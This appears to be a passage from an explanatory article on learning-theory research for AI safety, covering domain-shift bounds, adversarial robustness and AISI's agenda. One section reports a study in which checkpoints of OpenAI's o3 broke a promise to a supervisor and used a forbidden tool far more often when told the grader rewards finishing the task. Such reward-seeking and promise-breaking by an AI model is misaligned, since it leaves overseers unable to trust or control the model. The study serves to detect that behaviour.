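Estimating D requires inputs from the new source, which a developer may not have before deployment. D can also make the bound far too loose for flexible models. Suppose the old photographs show clear weather, the new ones show snow, and the class includes one classifier that always answers "no" and another that detects snow. These two never disagree on the old photographs and always disagree on the new ones. Then ½D is 1, so the bound is vacuous even if the trained network classifies signs in snow accurately.

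The sampling term is also large for neural networks. With a VC dimension of one million, even bringing this term below 1 takes about 670 million unlabelled examples from each source. Ben-David and colleagues suggest estimating the divergence by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. But finding the best classifier is usually computationally intractable, and a worse one makes the sources look more similar than they are.

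The joint error λ is even harder to estimate, because that requires labels from the new source, however much unlabelled data is available. For example, a spam filter might move to a new user whose email looks just like earlier users' email, so that D is zero. If earlier users marked newsletters as spam but this user wants to keep them, and newsletters make up 20 per cent of the email, λ is at least 20 per cent.

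A few labelled examples from the new source help. If training gives the new source's error a weight of α and the old source's error a weight of 1 − α, the bound's ½D + λ part is multiplied by 1 − α. At α = 0.8, that part shrinks by four-fifths, but the result then depends heavily on the small labelled sample. For a finished language model, Zhu and colleagues prove essentially a test-set bound, which uses only labelled tasks from the new source.

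### What a guarantee against attack costs

A bound on error under attack covers only the input changes assumed in the proof. Obtaining such a bound can require a lot of data, even for simple problems.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two classes of points that form overlapping Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. One training example can be enough to learn a classifier with ordinary error below 1 per cent, but learning one that resists an attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε takes on the order of ε²√d examples. No learning algorithm can do much better, since all of them need at least on the order of ε²√d / log d.

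Suppose d is 10,000, the class centres are at 1 and −1 in every coordinate, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier trained on one example can use that example as its weights, with the sign reversed if the label is −1. Its score on a new example is about 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost never wrong. But the noise makes the weights large, and an attacker who shifts each coordinate by 0.25 can lower the score by about 10,200, which flips about half of the predictions. Using the average of ten examples as weights, with signs reversed in the same way, cancels much of the noise. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 3,800 and almost always fails.

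How much extra training data a network needs to resist attacks depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues study inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, and find that rounding each coordinate to the nearer value removes the need for extra data. They suggest this is why networks resist attacks well on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the training images even under attack, but classified only 47 per cent of attacked test images correctly.

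*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, when the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution. This is compatible with the result for the Gaussian clouds because the theorem compares the requirements for the hardest distributions, where ordinary learning already needs many examples. Ordinary learning needs few examples for the Gaussian clouds, so robust learning can need many more.

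Protecting a model against most changes to its inputs can require fewer training examples than protecting it against all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a class of models for which full protection requires about log(1/ρ) times as many examples as protection that may fail on a fraction ρ of the possible changes. For ρ = 0.001, this factor is about 7, ignoring constants. The weaker protection is useful against random disturbances, but a determined attacker will look for the changes that still cause failures.

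### Which aim the model has learned

Training loss depends on a model's outputs, not on the reasons for them. Suppose one language model does what its developer intends, and another does whatever it expects its grader (the automatic process that scores its answers) to reward. If the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, both models get perfect scores, and training cannot favour one over the other. A bound on their scores on new tasks from the same source cannot distinguish them either.

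In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task.

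| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on the preference it attributed to the grader. Similarly, across 14 coding tests, the grader's preference increasingly influenced harmless style choices during training, such as single or double quotation marks. Behaviour in conflicts between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to every authority in the documents.

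The method usually identified the right aim in models trained to please a known party, but it was less reliable for a model trained to please users. The o3 evidence also comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. The effect may depend on the model or its training, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could also come from a poorly tuned test.

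More varied training may not solve the problem, because a model that correctly predicts each grader's preferences scores well in every environment. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of reward-seeking more likely, because a strategy that works in every environment is reinforced in all of them.

### What the AI Security Institute asks of theory

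AISI wants theory for steering training in progress, not only for evaluating the finished model. It asks researchers to find a few measurable quantities that predict where a training run will end and whether it will recover from a disturbance such as corrupted data. The central flow already predicts the loss and sharpness of small networks. Nobody has yet connected those quantities to traits such as honesty.

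Another question on the agenda is which optimisers and architectures favour helpful behaviour over deception. The comparisons of SGD and Adam show that an optimiser can change which features a network relies on, but those comparisons were of accuracy on photographs and text, not deception. The agenda also includes the question of what mini-batch noise, momentum and batch size contribute. Stability theory partly answers this by showing how they change the curvature at which training settles.

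AISI also asks for a PAC-Bayes or compression bound on the probability that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules) still works after training. The main obstacle is that these bounds assume new prompts come from the same source as the training attacks, while real attackers choose their prompts after studying the finished model.

Some failures will remain under any bound on average error, so AISI also looks for ways to limit what a system can do when it fails, or to let it decline risky cases. Suppose a system with an error rate of 0.1 per cent sends a person the 1 per cent of actions for which its confidence is lowest, and these include 90 per cent of its failures. Over a million actions, the person would review 10,000, and unreviewed failures would fall from 1,000 to 100.

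### Whether this research makes AI safer

The main argument for the research is that tests come too late. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, says it now gives tests of current models second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". A theory of training could help a developer foresee problems before paying for the full run.

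*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a prediction of this kind. Its starting point is the model as it stands after training on example answers and before reinforcement learning. Each batch of reinforcement learning then raises the log-weight of a behaviour by

κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant for the training recipe and π is the share of sampled answers that show the behaviour. Ā is the average advantage of those answers, meaning how far their reward exceeds that of other answers to the same question. At equal advantage, a behaviour found in 10 per cent of answers therefore gains ten times as fast as one found in 1 per cent. The developers fitted the constant to one run. They could then predict how much the rewards for different principles would rise, and how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

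The formula has limits that matter for safety. If a behaviour appears in one answer in a million, measuring π takes millions of samples. If reward-seeking earns the same reward as the intended behaviour, Ā is the same for both, so the reward does not select against reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its developers have tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

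Some alignment researchers think the work is too slow to matter. Several academic fields have tried for years to explain why deep learning works, and these researchers would rather study failures in current systems directly. The theory is still far from deployed systems. Most convergence proofs for large steps cover losses with a few parameters, and AISI describes a significant gap between theoretical models and typical training. But a theory can make useful predictions long before it is complete, as the Beam formula does with a single fitted constant.

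The objection that the research also speeds up AI progress is harder to answer. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al., 2026) extrapolates the final change in a model's weights from the early part of a training run. This makes training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance. A developer could also use the same kind of forecast to tell when a run is going wrong.

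Companies have a strong commercial reason to make training faster, so they would probably do much of that work anyway. They have less reason to study failures that do not lower a model's score. The safety case is therefore strongest for research on those failures, such as predicting reward-seeking or bounding the chance of a successful jailbreak, and weakest for general results on faster convergence.
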